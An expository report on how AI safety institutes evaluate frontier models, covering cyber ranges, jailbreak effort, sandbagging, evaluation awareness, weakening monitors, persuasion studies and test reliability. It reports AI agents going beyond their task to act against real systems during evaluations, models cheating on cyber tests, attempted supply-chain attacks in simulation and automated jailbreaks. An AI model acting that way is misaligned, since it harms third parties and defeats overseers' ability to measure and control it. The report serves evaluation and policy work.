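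The internet was the right comparison because anyone can already use it. But the participants only produced documents, and a person with a workable document still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. AISI also found that models struggled to complete a biological design task from start to finish, although they could find the necessary pieces in online databases. So by late 2025 there was good evidence that AI had weakened one barrier to biological misuse, but much less evidence about the barriers after it. Models had also passed the experts' 48% on AISI's chemistry questions, but the published evidence on chemistry was thinner because the uplift result concerned biology.

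Detailed reports of tests for severe harm could help an attacker. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding sensitive chemical, biological and cyber test material. Withholding this material also keeps the questions out of future models' training data.

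### Cyber offence

Cyber attacks are easier to imitate because testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. The simplest format is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. A computer can score the challenge, but it usually tests only one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network where the agent has to link many steps, as a real intruder would.

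In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of AISI's multi-step simulations from start to finish. The Trends Report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months. By May, AISI was reporting that it doubled every few months and that recent models were ahead of even that trend.

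The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest one. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run without human help, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

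Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. This is more convincing than success in a puzzle because the designers planted no route, so the model had to find weaknesses they did not know about.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The experiment is good evidence that a model can break into an unwatched network with decent protections, but weak evidence about a company whose staff would notice an intruder in the first hour. The next useful test would add defenders and correct the mistake. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*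 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for such a test. That seems right, since a company needs months to improve its defences and the missing evidence could easily arrive too late.

The two results came less than eight months apart. A standard that named The Last Ones as its test in April would already need another test, so a standard should specify how testers replace a range once models can solve it.

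### Testing the safeguards

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but most of the public uses it with the safeguards on. The risk from a closed model therefore depends on both its capabilities and the effort needed to bypass its safeguards.

AISI measures that effort by how long experts take to find a jailbreak, a way of making a model answer requests it should refuse. For some kinds of malicious request, this time differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If the weaker model took 15 minutes to jailbreak, the stronger would take ten hours. That could deter a curious teenager, but perhaps not a group with money and patience. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

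Measurements in expert hours can also go out of date. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated the search for jailbreaks, the hours a person would need to find one are a poor measure of protection. A standard should therefore require testers to repeat safeguard tests after any new attack method appears, even if the developer has not changed the model.

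An open-weight model needs another kind of protection, because anyone who has downloaded it can remove its refusals. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October, AISI assessed this for open-weight models of proteins and found that it was effective but might not last if someone trained the model further.

### What four to seven months of warning are worth

Open-weight models limit how long a developer's safeguards can protect everyone else. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

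The gap is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. If a closed model with a new hacking skill came out on 1 March and the gap were four to seven months, an open equivalent would follow between 1 July and 1 October. If an institute started testing on the day of release and needed six weeks, a water company would receive the warning in mid-April and have two and a half to five and a half months to act. If testers had access six weeks before release, the company would have four to seven months.

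Six weeks of earlier access is realistic. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A company that needs eight months to replace an old control system would still not finish in time, and would have to disconnect the system or add other protection in the meantime.

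Other measurements roughly agree with AISI's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a separate index by the research group Epoch AI and finds a gap at the upper end of AISI's range. The British and American institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it behind the leading American closed models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their tests included a benchmark of how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

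The gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, while open models have become better at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges, a lag of about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

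AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in late September. If the gap holds, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy might appear between late January and late April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a few models, and one unusually good release could bring the date forward. Even before then, criminals can jailbreak a closed model or use stolen access to it. The gap also applies only to cyber ability, so it does not show that defenders would have as long to prepare for biological misuse, where better vaccines or controls on materials may take years.

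### Why a failed test proves little

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure can have many causes. The testers may have written poor prompts, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. According to AISI, the best outside software for running a model as an agent in late 2024 raised success rates on one programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic set-up. In July 2026, AISI showed that letting agents use more computing power during a test changed both their measured ability and how fast the whole field seemed to be advancing. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of a model trying it unprompted.

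Attackers can also try more often than testers. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts. Testers who run it 12 times have a 54% chance of seeing no success at all, while a criminal who runs it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one. If each attempt cost $50, as the quickest Zero Energy run did, the 100 attempts would cost $5,000. Some failed attempts would alert the victim, but a criminal can move on to another.

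Testers should also read the record of a successful run before they count it, because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Checking a success is still far easier than ruling out every explanation for a failure.

Failed tests do provide some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If it can't manage much easier versions of a dangerous task, even after testers have worked hard to elicit its abilities, the task itself is probably well beyond it. How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is two years if the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, and one year if it doubles every four.

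A standard should not let anyone report that a model "cannot" do something. Testers should instead report that the model did not succeed with the stated tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and give the date on which the finding expires. AISI accepted a similar limit in 2024 when it judged the science too young to certify any system as safe. The section on reliability covers how many runs are enough and how to tell whether elicitation was good enough.

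### Loss of human control

For loss of control, testers need to know whether a model could evade its operators and whether it would try.

Testers can measure a model's ability to self-replicate much as they measure its ability to hack. Success rates on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60%, but those tasks were simplified, so the result does not mean that 60% of real escape attempts would succeed. To test whether a model will break rules, testers put it in a simulation where it could reach its goal by doing so. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

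A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on AISI's own research platform and took precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its recent research. An agent that can do this may behave well only because it knows it is being tested.

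Developers also use monitors, often other AI models, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop the agent before it does harm. This protection may be weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are declining in pre-deployment tests.

AISI's directors have wider doubts about present methods. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were "highly uncertain" about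 this forecast. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the letter and Burnham's account of it to a parliamentary committee.

The letter's criticism of present methods is better supported than its forecast. AISI's own work on monitoring supports the criticism, whereas the forecast depends on how fast AI research accelerates and whether safety research keeps up. An institute can act on the criticism without accepting the forecast. If its tests can't support a claim of safety, it should say so plainly in its reports and work on developing better tests.

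### Risks before release

Institutes first built their procedures around a model's public release. By October 2026, waiting until release was too late for some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing frontier systems and that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

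As with AI that does research, the danger can begin when a developer's own staff start using a model. The model may then have access to valuable systems before its safeguards are complete. It can cause harm even without a malicious customer, for example if it acts outside its instructions or someone steals it. Training can also be risky, because developers increasingly train agents on tasks that use real tools.

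OpenAI, a leading developer, proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

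Some laws already cover developers' internal use of their models. Maheshwari and colleagues cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers are expected to plan for the risks of such use. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training, internal deployment and containment among ten gaps in how the country governs AI. AISI wants to work with companies to develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. It does not seek to impose requirements itself.

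Voluntary work is a sensible way to begin, because nobody yet knows which tests work on a half-trained model. The difficulty is that the developer with the weakest controls has the least reason to take part. A standard could at least fix the points at which testing should happen, whoever has the power to require it:

- during training, when a model first exceeds the best existing model on general tests;
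- before staff use it for research or give it access to important internal systems;
- before release to the public;
- after release, when the developer adds tools or outsiders discover a better way to use it.

AISI suggested the first and last of these points in 2024. Light automated tests would be enough at most points, with deeper ones when the results are surprising. Testing at all of them would cost more than one test before release, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through training can still change its plans, which is harder the week before launch, when customers are waiting.

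### Safe conduct of dangerous tests

Evaluators can cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. In *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Abdullahi (2026) counts 19 such actions by agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

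AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume after three changes:

- tighter controls on access to the internet;
- monitoring of evaluations in real time, while they run;
- a reassessment of how the institute designs its evaluations and the environments in which they take place.

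The incident was one of several across the sector, so carelessness at one institute doesn't fully explain it. Cutting off an agent's internet access makes testing safer but less realistic. The agent can't look up documentation or download tools, so it may perform worse than it would for an attacker, and testers may underestimate the danger. Copying the useful parts of the internet into the sealed environment would recover some of the realism. Testers should still report the restriction, since it is another possible reason for a failed test.

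Real-time monitoring has a weakness if it relies mostly on AI monitors, because agents are becoming harder to monitor. A person should also watch the most dangerous tests, with the authority to stop a run immediately.

A standard should be as strict for evaluators as it is for developers. Before a dangerous test, someone outside the testing team should approve a written statement of what the agent may reach and which actions end the run. The team should also try to break out of its own test environment before the test begins. Afterwards, it should check the record for actions outside the task even when the final score looks normal, because an agent can harm someone and still reach the right answer. If the agent does cause harm, the evaluator should tell those affected at once and publish an account of what happened. AISI disclosed its incident publicly, but without a rule, a smaller private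 tester worried about losing contracts might not.

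## How can effects on society be evaluated?

Some harms appear only when many people use a system, and tests of its outputs can't show how large those harms will be. Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline 1% of the time. If 500 people ask for the deadline before an election, about five get a wrong answer. If ten million ask, about 100,000 do. The damage also depends on whether those people check elsewhere and whether the electoral authority notices and corrects the error in time.

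A rough formula separates the parts:

total effect = number of users × share exposed × average effect on each person exposed

An output test provides limited evidence about only the last of the three terms. Institutions can change all three, for example when a school bans a chatbot or an employer requires staff to use one.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each adding more context. The capability layer covers the system and its components, for example how often a model states something false. The human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use the system, for example whether they believe the false statement. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, for example whether people lose trust in the news.

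The layers lead to different questions about the three effects discussed below:

| Effect | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Can the model argue well, and are its claims true? | How far does a conversation change what someone thinks or does? | Do people meet such arguments in ordinary use, and do votes change? |
| Emotional reliance | Does the model encourage users to depend on it? | Do users become lonelier or more dependent over months? | Do people across the country spend less time together? |
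| Work | Can the model answer customers' questions? | Do staff who use it handle more calls? | How many jobs disappear or move, and where? |

Testers can work on all three layers at once. The Google DeepMind researchers surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few were at the other two. Their framework works better as a checklist than as a method. Testers can use it to identify missing evidence, but it does not remove the difficulty that many things besides AI affect trust in the news.

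### NIST's ARIA programme

The American attempt to test beyond the capability layer is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines fixed-prompt model testing, red teaming, and field testing, in which people use an application much as they normally would. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

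The pilot used harmless tasks to stand in for harmful ones. A television assistant had to avoid revealing plot twists, which represented private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, which represented the risks of personalisation, and a travel planner had to avoid confident falsehoods. Annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published these examples:

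| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because their tasks differed. But the three kinds of test gave quite different results for the same application. The television assistant looked safest with fixed prompts and worst with ordinary users. The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its fixed prompts were awkward. One asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another.

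Field testing in this form evaluates the human interaction layer but not the systemic one. For example, watching someone plan a single meal can't show how widespread use of meal planners would change a nation's diet.

ARIA is still active, and NIST is turning the pilot into guidance for others. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026. A month earlier, it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments. ARIA belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In March, NIST (2026) listed the laboratory separately from CAISI, as the American institute was then called. ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

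### Persuasion: experiments, then ordinary use

Persuasion suits experiments because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. The team came from the British institute and several universities. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

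Several changes made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
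| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which worries many people, added least to their effect. A model's size mattered less than what developers did with the model after building it. Picking the best drafts raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. An institute that tested only the largest models would miss such gains in smaller ones.

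The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of the claims made would be inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. A test of truthfulness therefore cannot replace a test of persuasion, because an accurate model might persuade just as well.

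About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. Effects on behaviour matter too. In the second experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for producing signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An institute that measured only opinions could therefore rank models in the wrong order for their effect on behaviour.

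All these participants were paid to talk to a persuasive AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied ordinary use instead. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

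Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the modified chatbot had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share reached 60%. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on those exposed was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Passing remarks probably also persuade less than a sustained argument.

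The experiment is good evidence that paid conversations overstate how much an ordinary assistant would change its users' politics, but it doesn't prove that the effect is negligible. A shift of one point among a million voters is 10,000 votes, but the confidence interval runs from 16,000 votes in the opposite direction to 37,000 in the intended one. The chatbot also waited for users to raise a suitable subject, so a campaign chatbot that starts conversations would need a separate test.

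### Emotional reliance: long trials and rare harms

Some people turn to chatbots for comfort or friendship. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot could be harming this user, or it could be the only help available to someone who was already alone.

It is hard to tell from surveys whether heavy use of AI companions makes people unhappy or unhappy people use them more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Following users over time helps establish which came first, but a bereavement could still cause both the heavy use and the unhappiness. Benefits and harms can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less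 loneliness but more problematic use. A test that measured only loneliness would miss the problematic use.

A randomised trial can test whether using an AI system causes an effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion daily for 21 days or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. This is useful evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, and surveys without a comparison activity could not have provided it.

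The trial was too small and short to settle much else. With about 90 people in each group, a study has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. To detect an effect of 0.1, which could matter across millions of users, researchers would need about 3,100 participants in total. People assigned to a companion may also react differently from lonely people who seek one out. A better trial would recruit existing users, change one feature, such as reminders to return to a conversation, for a random subset of them, and follow everyone for at least several months.

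Even a large trial can miss rare but severe harms. If one user in 1,000 became severely dependent, a group of 90 would have about a 9% chance of including such a person. Evaluators therefore also need reports from users, families and clinicians.

### Work: why a trend does not establish a cause

Call centres seem to be an easy case, because chatbots do much the same work as their staff. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that major American companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home while AI has been changing customer service.

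The Philippines has moved the other way. Outsource Accelerator reports that call-centre employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million.

These figures fit several explanations. AI may be replacing American workers while the Philippines gains for other reasons. AI may also be helping companies move work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when AI lowers the language barrier. Or companies may have cut costs in ways that had little to do with AI. If an American company cut 100 jobs and its Philippine supplier hired 80 people, an American institute would count 100 jobs lost, a Philippine one would count 80 gained, and the net loss worldwide would be 20.

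Even a well-measured rise in productivity isn't enough to predict whether a company will need more or fewer staff. Fortune cites research that found an average increase of 14% in hourly productivity. If the number of calls stayed the same, a company would need about 12% fewer staff (1 / 1.14 = 0.88). If cheaper service led customers to make 20% more calls, it would need about 5% more staff (1.20 / 1.14 = 1.05).

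The best practical method is to compare similar workplaces that adopt AI at different times. Suppose one group of call centres adopts a chatbot in January and its employment falls by 8% over the year. A similar group that adopts the chatbot a year later loses 5% over the same months. The estimated effect is a loss of 3 percentage points, because 5% of the jobs would probably have gone anyway. The estimate fails if the early adopters were already struggling, or if they took customers from the others. Evaluators can check for the first problem by comparing the two groups before January. They also need to know when each workplace adopted the chatbot, which national employment statistics rarely record.

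### When every user has an agent

Some group effects are easier to study because researchers can build a small society of AI agents and watch it. The agent teams described earlier shared one job. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent its own user and made the users compete for a scarce resource. It then compared these groups with a single agent that served everyone.

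In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. In larger groups, many agents never acted at all. In another setting, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic. When information about their condition arrived in pieces, the coordinator succeeded in 85% of cases and the separate agents in 70%. Agents that shared a food order or a holiday booking often paid before reading one another's messages.

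Each request was within the models' abilities, so tests of single agents would not have revealed these failures. At the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' success to 95% across all the scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. For the shared orders, the researchers blocked payment until an agent had read its messages. When they reran cases that had failed, 73% succeeded with this rule and 46% without it.

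Agents can also fail as a group by behaving too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number raised one model's average completions from 6.0 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.1.

An institute can use simulations like these to look for group effects before they reach the public. The simulations don't predict how common the effects will be. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios to create conflict, and a real clinic has receptionists who would step in.

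### Should a technical institute do this work?

One objection is that these subjects are too political. A government body that studies how to change citizens' opinions will attract suspicion, and someone has to decide which political claims count as accurate. A minister who dislikes a finding about jobs could put the institute's work on pathogens at risk. Another objection is that the effects are too diffuse. The call-centre figures show how easily an institute could announce a cause it had not established.

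A common argument is that an institute can measure an effect on society and let others decide how to respond. NIST already works this way, stating in a companion document for ARIA that it "does not define measurement thresholds". Similarly, a statistics office can publish the unemployment rate without deciding how generous benefits should be.

That separation holds only in part. Weidinger and colleagues point out that evaluation is "never neutral", because someone has to choose what to measure and what counts as good. An institute that studied only job losses would produce a different picture from one that also counted new jobs. An institute can limit this problem by publishing its questions and methods before it collects data, choosing political topics from both sides as the persuasion researchers did, and letting outsiders reanalyse the results. The objection about diffuse effects is a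 good reason to report uncertainty, but the effects are still worth measuring, since ministers will make decisions about AI and jobs with or without measurements.

### What can be standardised now

A standard can already require these studies to have a comparison group, random assignment where ethical, a preregistered plan and a follow-up after at least a month. Researchers should report behaviour separately from opinion and estimate how many people the effect would reach in ordinary use. Without that estimate, the experiment on hidden persuasion would have looked ten times as alarming.

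Access to data matters as much as study design, and most of the data is held only by developers. At a minimum, an institute needs the number of users, the share of conversations on the subject and the dates on which the developer changed the model or its standing instructions. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. With a dated record of changes, an outsider could work out when such behaviour began and how many people saw it. To protect privacy, the developer could run the institute's analysis on its own computers and return only totals, as the hospitals did in the sepsis study.

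Incident reports need a common form that records the product and version, what happened, how severe the harm was and what else might have caused it. Interpreting the reports also requires a count of users. If reports of severe dependence rose from 50 to 80 while users grew from one million to four million, the rate would have fallen from 50 per million to 20. That rate would still be uncertain, because publicity can prompt people to report and shame can stop them.

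An institute can also track indicators after deployment, such as call-centre employment by country or the time people spend with friends. It should choose them and record a baseline before a product spreads, so that nobody can later pick the indicators that suit their argument. If an indicator changes suddenly, the institute should study the cause before deciding whether the product is responsible.

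Evaluators cannot yet set a pass mark for any of these effects. A two-point change in opinion might come from a health service correcting a myth or from a company protecting its profits, and the same chatbot could reduce employment in one country and raise it in another. Developers' conduct is easier to judge. A standard could prohibit developers from giving a chatbot hidden instructions to change users' political views, and an auditor could check compliance by reading the chatbot's standing instructions and testing its replies, without having to prove that any votes had changed.

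## When is a test result reliable enough to go into a standard?

A test belongs in a standard only if it measures what its users intend (construct validity), its results hold in real use (external validity), and another team can repeat it and get much the same answer (reproducibility). Adding questions can make a test easier to reproduce, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Tests that fail each requirement

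The Network, the international group of institutes, tests its own methods as well as models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on AI agents in which all three kinds of failure occurred.

Construct validity failed in a test of whether agents leak sensitive information. A small open-weight model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, so it appeared safer in Farsi. Canadian researchers concluded that it was only less capable in Farsi. It was worse at following Farsi instructions, including the malicious ones testers had planted, and its tools failed more often. The researchers expect it to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improves. NIST gives the more familiar example of claiming that a model can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on a set of problems.

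Tests that hid malicious instructions in web pages and social media profiles lacked external validity. Some agents passed because they copied the instruction as ordinary text and never treated it as a command. Such an agent might still obey a real attacker who words the instruction better.

In one reproducibility check, two models attempted each of 79 hacking challenges ten times. One model solved 45 of the challenges (57%) in some attempts but not in others. A single run would therefore give a list of the model's abilities that depended partly on chance. The average over all 79 challenges varies less between runs, so a rule that depends on one task needs many more repetitions than one that depends on an average.

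### The Network's guidance of July 2026

The Network completed its first best-practice document at the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarised it on 24 July. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is meant for third-party evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer. It covers existing automated tests, in which software scores the answers. Suppose a health ministry asks an evaluator whether a language model could help hospital staff check for dangerous drug interactions. The evaluator would work through these steps:

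1. Objective. State why the test is needed, which here is to decide whether to start a pilot.
2. Definition. Say exactly what the test will measure, such as "identifies dangerous interactions between commonly prescribed drugs", and what it leaves out, such as dosage.
3. Benchmark. Survey existing tests and read some of their questions. Check their difficulty, their variety and whether the model may have trained on them, and look for scores from pharmacists to compare with.
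4. Protocol. Fix the prompts, settings and scoring. Every model must face the same scoring, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
5. Elicitation. Improve the prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. The Network suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It describes mixing these sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.
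6. Graders. If a language model marks the answers, compare its marks with those of people on a representative sample.
7. Logs. Start with a small trial, then keep every answer and grade along with the model version, settings and provider. Providers can serve the same model in versions with different abilities, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money.

The document leaves out red-teaming, agents, expert assessments, human uplift studies and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). Most evidence about severe harm comes from these kinds of tests. AISI reports that the Network will focus particularly on agents next.

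It also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret results. The second gap is serious for anyone writing a standard, because two evaluators could follow all seven steps, both get a score of 83%, and give the ministry opposite advice.

### How the American and European documents differ

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the American institute released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a similar scope, but the draft has a part on analysing and reporting results. The draft advises evaluators to report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*).

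Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers who measured the reliability of AI agents, objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It recommends making repetition a basic requirement, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. It also warns that if an answer key is wrong, testers will record an agent that confidently gives the right answer as overconfident.

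Both documents are voluntary guidance. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has more legal weight, since developers can sign it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Network notes that an appendix to this chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the experiment.

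That list does not name construct validity. Even if the Farsi test had run without a fault and a second team had reproduced the score, a reader would still have mistaken incompetence for safety. A national standard should therefore add construct validity to the EU's three requirements. It can also borrow strong elicitation and safety margins from METR's (2025) template for developers' safety frameworks, which draws on the code. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practical methods from fields such as psychology, economics and biology.

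### How much a score can establish

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, or 60%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger subject, the standard error measures how much the score would vary between samples:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for a score of 60% it runs from 53% to 67%. To halve that margin, testers need four times as many questions.

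The Network's suggested split can therefore make the final score less precise. If an evaluator reserves a quarter of a 200-question benchmark for the final score, that score rests on only 50 questions, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to 14. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and with a small benchmark it would be better to tune on fewer questions.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, published the Canadian institute's advice on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a model with 83 correct answers out of 100, and cautions that a model with 87 may be no better. Comparing intervals is crude, though, because both models usually answer the same questions. It is better to count the questions that only one of them got right. On 100 questions, a lead of four could easily be luck. Even if the leader got everything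 right that its rival did, plus four more, two equally good models would split those four questions that unevenly one time in eight. On 1,000 questions, the intervals for scores of 83% and 87% still overlap slightly. But if only the leader got 100 of the questions right, and only its rival got another 60 right, luck would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 500.

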